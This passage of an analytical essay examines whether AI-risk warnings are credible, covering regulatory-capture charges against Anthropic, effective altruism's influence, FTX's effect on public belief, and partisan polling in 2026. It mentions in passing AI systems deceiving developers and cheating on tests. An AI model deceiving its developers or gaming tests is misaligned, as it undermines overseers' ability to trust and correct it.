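Dario Amodei's reply relies on exemptions like this. According to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026), he wrote that the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below a set level of revenue or training cost, so they slow the leading laboratories and leave room for smaller rivals. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. This is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups but a weaker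 one to the suspicion that market leaders want protection from growing challengers, since, relative to its size, the company with revenue of $600 million bears a burden about 80 times as heavy as the largest company does.

Meta could pay any plausible compliance bill, so Erickson's version requires Anthropic to want a different kind of rule, one that restricts the release of open models. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* reports that 25 companies published a letter in July 2026 supporting models that anyone can download, and that Anthropic was conspicuously absent. Amodei responded that the company had never advocated banning such models.

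Alarm about AI can also help a company even if no new law follows. Calling a product dangerous suggests that it is powerful, which may attract investors and free publicity. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* argues that companies have learned to use people's appetite for apocalypse to win attention. A firm that talks about risk may also seem more responsible than its rivals, to customers and to the researchers it hopes to hire.

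But alarm can also hurt a company. It can turn customers and voters against AI, give lawyers evidence that the company knew of a danger, and encourage laws that delay its products. Anthropic's warnings have also antagonized an administration that is a potential customer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure, and that worried employees keep resigning in order to speak. A company that wanted to profit from fear would presumably encourage its employees to talk about the risk. This is strong evidence against a marketing campaign that involves the whole staff, but weaker evidence against one run by executives, who may prefer to control the message themselves.

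The conflict of interest is real, and it affects some warnings more than others. A chief executive who says that his technology could transform or destroy the world risks little and may help his company's share price, so he might well say it whether or not it was true. He gives up more, and deserves more credit, when he publishes a test in which his own product behaved badly or asks for a law that would delay its release. An employee who resigns to give the same warning no longer has a salary to protect, though he may gain an audience.

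Financial interests also affect the people who dispute the warnings. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025), belongs to a firm that invested in it. Many effective altruists also have reasons to want AI companies to prosper. According to Pirate Wires (2026), share sales at the leading companies could release well over $100 billion for philanthropy, some of it for EA causes. A long pause in AI development would put much of that money at risk.

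The charge of regulatory capture therefore concerns the honesty of some of the people giving warnings. It is a good reason to give Anthropic's unsupported opinion less weight, but it barely applies to Hinton, who has no AI company to protect.

### One campaign or many opinions?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. DataRepublican describes in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material* how right-wing commentators on X suspected a campaign and began tracing the finances of people who called for a slowdown. They kept finding effective altruists, and the label became attached to those calling for a slowdown.

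Wang (2026) makes the fullest version of this charge in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*. Wang alleges a premeditated effort to use the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. On 28 July, about 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Wang links both to EA through their leaders' careers or their donors.

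Some of these links are solid, including one Guidelight leader's talk at an EA conference in 2016, but others are weak. The same man was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund, but he held that post from 2024 to 2025, after FTX had collapsed. Wang also counts the other leader's work at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder is best known for promoting technological progress. Such links can show that the organisers moved in the same circles, but they are poor evidence that anyone planned the campaign before the break-in, which OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed themselves, or that 1,300 employees were following instructions.

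The argument is stronger when it doesn't assume a plot. Open Philanthropy set out to make AI risk a respectable subject and spent years paying people to study it. That money must explain some of the agreement among them. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar argument about Congress, saying that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funder. Horizon replied that it does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their ideology. Even if that is true, it may not fully answer him. Most people who apply to spend a year on AI risk already think it matters, so a funder that chooses the subject has little need to select for opinions.

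Effective altruists partly accept the claim about their influence, but they see that influence as an achievement. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP interviewed at an EA conference, said that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. Someone has to fund the first research on any neglected danger, and having the same funder doesn't make the findings false.

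This charge is relevant to how independently the signatories reached their views. The 1,300 signatures should count as far fewer than 1,300 separate judgments, since the signatories read one another's work and answered the same appeal. But most of them also know the technology firsthand, and they were asking the government to slow down their own employers.

### Bankman-Fried as a parallel

Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the American military. In September 2026, he published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), in which he called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He compared its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to make others comply. According to the Free Press Journal's summary, he offers Bankman-Fried as a cautionary parallel.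 Bankman-Fried said he would give away his fortune to protect humanity from existential risk, and he stole billions of dollars from his customers.

Someone who believes he is saving every future generation can justify almost any deception to himself, because the harm will look small in comparison. His apparent selflessness also makes other people less likely to check what he is doing. We should therefore not treat a claim to be protecting humanity as evidence of honesty.

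It doesn't follow that the claim is evidence of dishonesty. Bankman-Fried lied about where his customers' money was, which has no bearing on whether an AI system cheated on a test. Extending his case to the whole movement would require evidence that effective altruists deceive people more often than comparable donors and researchers do, and one fraud can't establish that. His case is most relevant to claims that nobody outside the movement can check.

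The comparison with Lenin concerns who should make decisions about AI. It has some force against a network that places its own fellows in Congress, and less against people asking elected legislators to pass a law, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Sankar also reports that effective altruists consider shrimp welfare an urgent priority. This concerns only the group, but it gives a reader who already thinks these people look down on him another reason not to side with them. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* gives readers on the left a different reason to dislike them, arguing that the movement offers billionaires a moral excuse for their wealth.

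### From poverty to AI

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, writing for Techdirt, accuses effective altruism of a bait-and-switch, saying its founders planned from the start to attract donors with global poverty and then lead them towards AI. Her best evidence comes from effective altruists' own forums. In 2011 one influential member told a high-school student that an EA careers group was right to talk publicly about lives saved and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI charities, agreed that the movement should be "kind of quiet" about AI in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had written in 2013 that he valued the rest of EA mainly for bringing people to the existential-risk cause. Some newcomers later said they had felt misled.

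These quotations show that several prominent members favoured concealment, but not that everyone followed a single plan. They come from people with different roles over many years, and one of the documents Weiss-Blatt cites is a 2019 guide telling members to mention a range of causes so that newcomers would not feel deceived. Many members may also have started with poverty and then changed their minds. Brandes told AFP that he had found the focus on AI off-putting until he was persuaded. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but if it is true, poverty was never just a way to attract recruits.

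Weiss-Blatt's charge is dishonesty, which is worth taking seriously when an EA organisation describes its own aims. But it does not fit well with the accusation that effective altruists invented a danger for profit, because the members she quotes played down their fear of AI, which they expected to put off recruits. Her evidence gives readers reason to distrust the movement's early recruiting material, but also to believe that its leaders meant what they told one another about AI.

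## Did the collapse of FTX make AI warnings less believed?

Pollsters have measured how many people know of the effective altruism movement and what they think of it, but apparently not whether the collapse of FTX changed anyone's response to a warning about AI. For the collapse to have made someone believe such a warning less, that person must have heard of effective altruism, connected it with the fraud and thought less of it as a result. They must also have recognised the warning as coming from the movement, and believed it less for that reason.

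### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student when William MacAskill persuaded him that he could do a lot of good by earning a fortune and giving it away. He founded FTX in 2019, and in February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. MacAskill advised the fund, and AI safety was among its main interests. According to Charity Wizard's *Two Crises for Effective Altruism, and a Wider Sector Question* (2023), FTX's charities committed several hundred million dollars to causes including AI safety, pandemic preparedness and political advocacy. FTX also paid $6.5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, the organiser of the extinction statement.

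FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw money it no longer had. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same week. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

Much of the money FTX had promised to charities never arrived, so some safety researchers lost funding regardless of whether people still trusted them. When a group closes for lack of money, people hear fewer warnings, but that doesn't make them less likely to believe the ones they still hear.

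### How many Americans had heard of effective altruism?

Most of the polling comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that is part of the effective altruism world. Its study *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* surveyed 6,130 American adults in April 2022, seven months before the collapse. Participants were given a long list of terms, to hide the survey's real subject, and ticked the ones they had heard of. Those who ticked "effective altruism" then explained what they thought it meant.

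The researchers sorted the explanations with two tests. To pass the strict test, a person had to say something they were unlikely to have guessed, such as that the movement uses evidence to get the most good out of donations. A vaguer answer passed the loose test if it probably showed some familiarity. The tests are necessary because some people say they have heard of things when they can't have. In 2024, 8% said they had heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had invented.

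| When Rethink Priorities asked | Adults surveyed | Claimed to know EA | Passed the loose test | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | about 1,300 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

Awareness probably didn't fall as much as the table suggests, because the later surveys did more to exclude answers that people had looked up. In the 2022 survey, 10.4% of those who passed the strict test also claimed to know "gastronomic realism", an obscure term that only 2.8% of the whole sample claimed to know, so some of them had presumably searched for the answers. The surveys make it unlikely that FTX caused a large rise in awareness, although a rise of half a percentage point would be hard to detect. No later survey appears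 to have come out, so the figures stop more than a year before the Trump administration's attacks on the movement.

A YouGov poll of 1,000 people in October 2023 gave a much higher figure, 22%. Rethink Priorities' reply, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, called that result "exceptionally unlikely to be true", because YouGov had relied on people's own claims to know the movement. YouGov also reported that 81% of those who said they knew the movement approved of it, but many of them were probably responding to the words "effective" and "altruism" rather than to the movement itself.

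Far more people had heard of Bankman-Fried than of effective altruism, the movement he gave to. In early 2025, 20% of Americans said they had heard of him and 16% said they had heard of FTX, both slightly lower than the year before. These figures rely on untested claims, so they are somewhat inflated too, but most people who remember the fraud evidently know little or nothing about the movement.

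Opinion of Sam Bankman-Fried soured in the year after FTX collapsed. In YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022), which polled 1,000 adults about a week after the bankruptcy, 16% had a favourable opinion of him and 26% an unfavourable one. YouGov (2023) reported 37% favourable and 13% unfavourable as his trial began, but it almost certainly swapped the two numbers, because the same article says that opinions of him had got worse.

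### What did people who knew the movement think of it?

Rethink Priorities surveyed American university students between November 2022 and February 2023, when the FTX scandal was freshest. Most had never encountered effective altruism. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had heard it, according to *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a summary posted on the movement's online forum in June 2023.

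Some copies of the summary give 18 instead of 13. The author originally wrote 18, but corrected the post after a reader pointed out that this would be 7.7% of the 233. The author explained that 18 people in the whole survey had mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, but only 13 of them had encountered effective altruism.

The same reader's more serious objection was that someone who first heard of the movement from a roommate in 2020 and lost respect for it in 2022 would answer both questions without mentioning FTX. Asking students directly whether they had any concerns about effective altruism would have been a better test. The summary also reports that student organisers, polled in May 2023, rated their worry about how people on campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they hadn't seen any effect, but students who had been put off might not have told the organisers.

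The national surveys suggest that the FTX scandal hurt effective altruism's reputation among the few people who connected the two. In *Pulse 2024*, the first wave of Rethink Priorities' regular national survey, nine people alluded to FTX when they explained effective altruism, and all nine disliked the movement. They made up more than half of everyone who knew of it and disliked it. But only 73 of the 4,890 participants had passed either test, so that share rests on very few people. Mentioning FTX was also enough to pass the strict test, so someone who knew only about the fraud counted as well informed about the movement.

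Nine people out of 73 is about 12%. In the 2023 summary, around 1% of members of the public who knew of effective altruism mentioned FTX. The summary doesn't include its criteria for who counted as knowing the movement, and a looser definition would produce a larger group with a smaller share mentioning FTX. The difference is weak evidence that the association between the movement and FTX had grown.

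The 2025 wave asked everyone whether they had heard of FTX, rather than relying on people to mention it unprompted. Among people who passed the strict test, Rethink Priorities found that those who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 for those who had not. Among those who passed the loose test, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. Both differences are statistically significant, but people who follow financial news may view the movement less favourably for other reasons. Even so, 65–70% of those who knew of effective altruism viewed it positively.

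Attitudes also shifted among people whom the scandal could hardly have influenced. At the end of each wave, participants who had never heard of effective altruism read a short description of it, which mentioned AI as one of the risks the movement works on. The share who responded positively fell from 64% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Among Republicans it fell from 59% to 50%, and among Democrats from 73% to 67%. Most of the shift was to neutral responses, and the researchers describe the overall change as small. These participants couldn't have held FTX against a movement they hadn't heard of, so something else must have made their responses less positive, and it could also have affected people who had heard of the movement.

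### The reaction inside the movement

Effective altruists reacted much more strongly to the collapse than the public did. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed 1,312 of them. Their average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a 10-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November, and the median fell from 8 to 7.

The half-point drop in satisfaction is large relative to the spread of answers, at about 0.7 standard deviations by the researchers' estimate. Most answers fall within a narrow range because people who are very unhappy with a movement rarely stay to fill in its surveys. Of the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% rated December lower than the earlier period, 53% rated them the same and only 4% rated December higher. However, respondents gave both ratings after the collapse, and they may have remembered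 being more satisfied earlier than they really were.

About 31% of the effective altruists surveyed said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with it publicly. Fewer, 25%, said that FTX had given them concerns about its principles or philosophy. People who prioritized long-term causes, which include AI risk, were less concerned on every question than those who prioritized global poverty. The effective altruists most worried about AI therefore seem to have been the least troubled by FTX's collapse.

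The June 2023 summary concluded that the crash had not affected feelings towards effective altruism very much overall. That October, another forum member published a rebuttal that looked at the same surveys, called several of the results alarming and complained that the summary had left out the 38%. The rebuttal then turned to what people had done:

- New pledges to give away 10% of income had fallen by about 70% from the year before.
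- The movement's newsletter, which had gained about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse, was losing about 150 a month.
- The number of people donating each month through EA Funds, which pools gifts to the movement's causes, was about 20% lower in September 2023 than a year earlier.

High inflation and the fall in cryptocurrency prices could also have reduced giving. The rebuttal argued that the timing pointed to FTX. Bitcoin had lost about two-thirds of its value before the exchange collapsed, and American inflation had begun climbing in spring 2021, but donations and subscriptions began to fall just as FTX failed. The timing is good evidence against those two explanations, but it does not separate disillusionment from lost money, because FTX had also been paying for outreach. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, however, later released figures that showed no large effect.

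The summary was mostly right that outsiders had barely noticed, and the rebuttal was right that people close to the movement were pulling back. Neither point shows whether people believed AI warnings less. A drop in pledges to fight malaria, for example, probably doesn't reflect doubts about misalignment.

The collapse may have changed who appears to be giving the warnings. In a follow-up survey of 398 effective altruists a year later, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas. A listener who doesn't know that a speaker belongs to the movement can't discount his warning for that reason, but if she finds out later, she may conclude that he was hiding something.

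### How far could the scandal have moved national opinion?

Suppose that a share *k* of the public knows of effective altruism, that a share *l* of those people connect it with FTX, and that a share *s* of those who make the connection stop believing AI warnings because of it. The direct effect on national opinion is then:

fall in belief = k × l × s

| Assumption | Know the movement (k) | Connect it with FTX (l) | Stop believing (s) | Fall in national belief |
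|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2024 figures | 2% | 12% | 25% | 0.06 points |
| Generous | 6.7% | 50% | 25% | 0.8 points |
| Everyone who knows the movement stops believing | 2% | 100% | 100% | 2 points |

The 25% is a guess, since nobody has measured *s*. But even if every American who passed the loose test in 2024 had believed AI warnings and then stopped, belief would have fallen by two percentage points, which is less than the margin of error in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people.

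The 12% may be too low, because it includes only people who mentioned FTX unprompted. But the falls in the table are too large, because they are calculated as if everyone who knows the movement initially believed the warnings.

Americans' worry about AI grew after FTX collapsed. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* found that more American adults worried about AI in 2024 than in 2023, although 60% still reported little daily worry. Of three views of AI development, participants agreed most with the one that AI could seriously endanger humanity and might need regulation or even a pause. FTX may still have done damage, since worry might have grown faster without the collapse. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the release was a large enough change to hide almost any effect of a scandal at a crypto exchange.

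The calculation also leaves out people who learn of the connection when they hear the warning. The machine-shop owner might first hear of effective altruism from a news report saying that the charity director's group took money from Bankman-Fried. About a fifth of Americans recognise his name, so a single sentence could make the link clear to many people who would fail both of Rethink Priorities' tests. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot experiment suggests that one short message of this kind can make a source less persuasive.

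### Does it matter what the cause is called?

Some effective altruists have wondered whether to drop the movement's name and talk only about particular risks. In three pilot studies, Rethink Priorities tested how much people liked various names and descriptions.

One study showed about 2,100 American adults a name, a description, or both. "Longtermism", the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, did badly in every version, and people most often chose it as their least favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well. Most names, including "effective altruism", drew more neutral answers when shown alone, probably because people didn't know what they meant.

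In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions together. They liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction best, with effective altruism, effective giving and climate change action slightly behind. Longtermism was far less popular than any of these. The researchers estimate that about 70% of people would choose effective giving, the second least popular item, over longtermism. Participants most wanted to learn more about AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction.

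Forecasters in an online prediction market did not expect this result. They gave effective giving a 72% chance of being more popular than AI safety in Britain, and they were wrong about four of the six comparisons they bet on.

The remaining study asked roughly 1,400 American adults how much they would like a movement that gave resources to various causes, each described in a milder or a more controversial way. For AI, the milder version described making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, and the more controversial one mentioned threats that could cause human extinction. The more controversial versions were generally less popular, but the size of the difference varied widely by cause. Liking a cause is also different from believing in the danger, since a person might dislike hearing about extinction because she fears it could really happen.

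These studies are a reason to say "AI safety" rather than "longtermism", which sounds abstract and puts people off. They provide little evidence about FTX's effect, because most participants had no earlier impression of the movement that the scandal could have damaged. None of the studies tested whether people believed an AI warning after being told it came from effective altruists. The names they tested referred to causes and ideas rather than to the people giving warnings. If the charity director calls his work "AI safety", that won't change what a listener already knows about who pays him.

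### Donors, journalists and officials

The figures are very different for people whose job is to know about such things. In the April 2022 survey, 11.7% of Americans with a graduate degree passed the loose test, compared with 3.7% of those who had only finished high school. Rethink Priorities' later work suggests that awareness on elite American campuses could average more than 10%. It is surely higher still among technology reporters or congressional advisers on AI.

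Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of a group of AI advisers know the movement, 90% of those connect it with FTX, and a quarter of those who make the connection stop believing its warnings. Belief within the group would fall by 18 points, 300 times the national figure in the first row of the table. A scandal could therefore leave the polls unchanged and still affect a hearing in Congress.

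The evidence on such people is mostly anecdotal. According to fundraisers cited in the June 2023 summary, a couple of significant donors had become more wary of funding movement-building, a few others were giving more to fill the gap, and most had changed little. The summary's best guess was that fundraising for specific causes had hardly suffered. If that is right, donors distinguished between the movement and the problems it works on. However, fundraisers mostly hear from donors who are still in contact with them, so their reports may understate the damage.

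The summary also mentions claims that people who work in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. Its author found this plausible but suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much other people care about the movement's troubles. Either could be true, and nobody offered numbers to support either view.

Journalists and governments didn't stop listening to AI warnings after November 2022. Newspapers around the world reported the extinction statement in May 2023. On 1 November that year, the day before the jury convicted Bankman-Fried, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged at a British summit that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. This rules out a general collapse of credibility, but not the possibility that individual editors or officials gave less weight to people they connected with FTX, particularly since the public didn't associate Hinton and Bengio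 with the company.

### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have measured belief in an AI warning after attributing it to effective altruists or mentioning FTX alongside it, so the claim that the scandal made AI warnings less credible is untested. The surveys can't test it because people who know about FTX differ in other ways from those who don't, and because people can dislike a movement and still believe what its members say.

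An experimenter could give everyone except a control group the same 200-word warning about a real test in which an AI system deceived its developers, and vary only the sentence about the speaker.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Control | An article of the same length about something else |
| Neutral | The warning, from a researcher at an AI safety institute |
| Movement | The same, adding that effective altruists fund the institute, with a one-line definition |
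| Fraud | The same as the neutral version, adding that a major donor to the institute went to prison for fraud |
| Both | The same, adding that effective altruists fund the institute and that one of them, Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud |

Before and after reading, participants would estimate the probability, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause a catastrophe. Any institute might lose credibility if it had taken a criminal's money, so the experimenter needs the version that mentions only fraud to distinguish reactions to the movement from reactions to the crime.

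The share of the warning's effect that the attribution destroys is:

discount = 1 − (belief in the "both" group − belief in the control group) / (belief in the neutral group − belief in the control group)

If average belief were 20% in the control group, 28% in the neutral group and 26% in the "both" group, the discount would be 1 − 6/8, or 25%, which is close to the loss DiGiuseppe and Robison measured with their chatbot.

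A discount of that size is hard to detect, because the experimenter would be looking for a difference of two points among people whose answers vary enormously. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual level of significance, when answers have a standard deviation σ, each group needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

With σ = 25 and δ = 2, the study would need about 2,450 people per group, or more than 12,000 in all. Adjusting for what each person believed beforehand would lower that to about 880 per group if answers before and after correlated at 0.8. A study with 150 people per group could detect the loss of a warning's entire effect, but would probably miss the loss of a quarter of it, and its author might wrongly conclude that FTX makes no difference.

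The experimenter should also find out whether any discount is reasonable. Before showing the warning, she could ask people how likely the speaker is to be reliable, and how likely he would be to give the warning if he were unreliable. She could then use Bovens and Hartmann's formula to calculate how much each person's estimate of the danger should change. Someone who gives the danger a 10% chance, thinks the speaker has a 30% chance of being reliable, and expects an unreliable speaker to warn half the time should move to about 17%. If they stay at 10%, they are discounting the warning more than their stated distrust justifies, and identity protection becomes a more plausible explanation. Even a perfect match with the formula wouldn't prove that they were impartial, since their distrust might come from dislike.

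Asking participants again a month later would show whether the effect lasts. The study could also offer them a link to the full test results, much as Zhang offered *Nature* articles, to see whether the attribution makes them less willing to look.

The experiment would measure the effect of learning about the connection today, which isn't quite what happened in 2022. To estimate the damage the collapse has done so far, a researcher would have to combine the result with the number of people who already know about the connection, and very few members of the public do. Reporters and legislative staff are more important to study but also more difficult, because many of them have known about FTX for years. Reading about it again might not change their minds even if it did the first time. An experimenter could avoid this problem by asking them to judge researchers whose funding they don't already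 know.

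## Did the 2026 attacks on effective altruism split the public by party?

In September 2026 the Trump administration told the country that fears about AI came from effective altruists. The message went to the whole country, so researchers can't compare people who heard it with a randomly chosen group who didn't. The evidence consists of opinion polls from before and after. They show that Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but this gap began growing before the campaign, largely because Democrats were becoming more worried.

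### The campaign

The attacks followed two months of alarm inside the industry, which began with the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' open letter in July. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published a blog post calling for a slowdown. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk also thought it was time to pace AI development, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

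Trump responded on Monday 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over". He called the whole thing a hoax, and on social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, as Scribner reported. Early that week the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". The administration's main argument was that such thinking would let China overtake the United States.

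Trump denied the danger itself, which gave Republicans a party cue about the claim. The Defense Department attacked the people who warned of it, and its slogan presented them as an out-group. Very few Americans could explain what effective altruism was in 2025, so many who saw the slogan would have learned little about the movement except that the department called it un-American.

Republicans also heard the opposite from someone on their own side. On 15 September, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined a Washington forum with Sanders at which speakers demanded a much stronger response to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Later that month, Trump met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, which would make little sense if the danger were a hoax.

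### What cue theory predicts

If party cues work here as they do in experiments, Republicans should have become less worried after 14 September. Worry should fall most among Trump's firmest supporters and people who follow politics closely, because they are the most likely to hear what he said and to care. Worry about human extinction should also fall more than worry about inequality or hacking, because he dismissed the idea of AI taking over.

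The theory is less helpful for predicting the size of the fall. Party cues shifted opinion enormously when Cohen attached them to invented welfare plans, but hardly at all when they appeared in real news coverage. Democrats might have moved too. Trump is an out-group messenger to them, so hearing him call the danger a hoax could have made them more worried, much as Democratic warnings about the climate seem to have made some Republicans more sceptical.

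Because both parties can move, a gap between them in October doesn't show what the campaign did. A pollster needs to ask the same question before and after:

change in gap = (Democrats after − Democrats before) − (Republicans after − Republicans before)

Suppose that after the campaign 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans see a high risk of extinction. If the figures beforehand were 40% and 32%, the gap has doubled because Republicans became less worried, as the theory predicts. If they were 32% and 24%, the gap has also doubled, but because Democrats became more worried while the Republican figure stayed the same.

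### Where the parties stood before September

Researchers who looked for partisanship over AI in 2024 and 2025 found little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* summarises a *PNAS Nexus* study by Dror Walter and colleagues. They asked a national sample of adults about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, including their credibility, prudence and willingness to correct mistakes. People thought worst of AI scientists, mainly because they believed AI research was causing unintended consequences. Their opinion did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025. But Republicans and Democrats disagreed less about AI than about climate science or science in general. Walter said in 2025 that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

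The parties did differ. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,800 adults. Average agreement that AI poses significant danger was 1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, with Republicans agreeing least, Democrats most, and independents in between. That April, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity, while 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). They reported that party had no significant effect on opinions about regulation after they adjusted for ideology, education, age and other characteristics. But adjusting for ideology removes much of what makes Democrats and Republicans different, so this result is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

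In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) used an experiment to try to explain the lack of conflict. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three invented political statements about how AI and automation would affect the economy, and a control group read nothing. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and higher productivity, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition on Change.org.

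The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements did not push opinions further apart, because the pessimistic one had more effect on people who started out positive about the technology, and the optimistic one on people who started out negative. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians avoided the subject because talking about it would neither mobilise voters nor divide them.

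That result is weaker evidence about September 2026 than the paper's phrase "politicizing AI" implies. The statements were about jobs and growth, not extinction, and did not come from any real leader. Nobody in the experiment learned that their own party took one side and their opponents the other, which is the information that swayed Cohen's students. The experiment suggests that political argument about AI need not polarise people while the parties stay out of it, but in September a president took a side.

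### What the polls found in September and October

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, and 63% of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *The Blaze*, a conservative outlet, divided the answers by 2024 presidential vote and stressed how alike the two sides were. Later polls found wider gaps. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey for *The Economist* in which Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found the same pattern on the pace of AI development, though 64% of Americans in their poll thought it was too fast, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, ABC News,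 *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about specific dangers, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

The table lists these alongside earlier polls, including Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) and YouGov surveys from the spring and summer.

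| Interviews | Source | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Eichen and colleagues | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| By March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| June 2026 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56% | 49% | 7 |
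| 25–27 July 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico, in The Blaze | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72% (left) | 61% (right) | 11 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| 9–13 October 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

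The questions differ from row to row, and the size of a party gap depends heavily on what people are asked and which answers the pollster counts. The apparent widening in the last column may therefore not mean that the country divided as the campaign went on.

In the Politico poll, the size of the partisan gap depends on which answers are counted. Among both Trump's voters and his opponents, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a "significant" risk brings the totals to 34% of Trump's voters and 43% of his opponents, a gap of 9 points. Adding those who saw a "moderate" risk brings them to 61% and 72%, a gap of 11 points.

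A very broad category can also hide a difference between the parties. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. With nearly everyone in that category, the parties can't differ by much. YouGov's question in late September counted only people who thought the risks very serious, which leaves more room for a difference. YouGov also polled for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, finishing on the day its survey for *The Economist* began. Most respondents to the CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that views did not closely follow partisanship. The parties are unlikely to have split in the short time between the two surveys.

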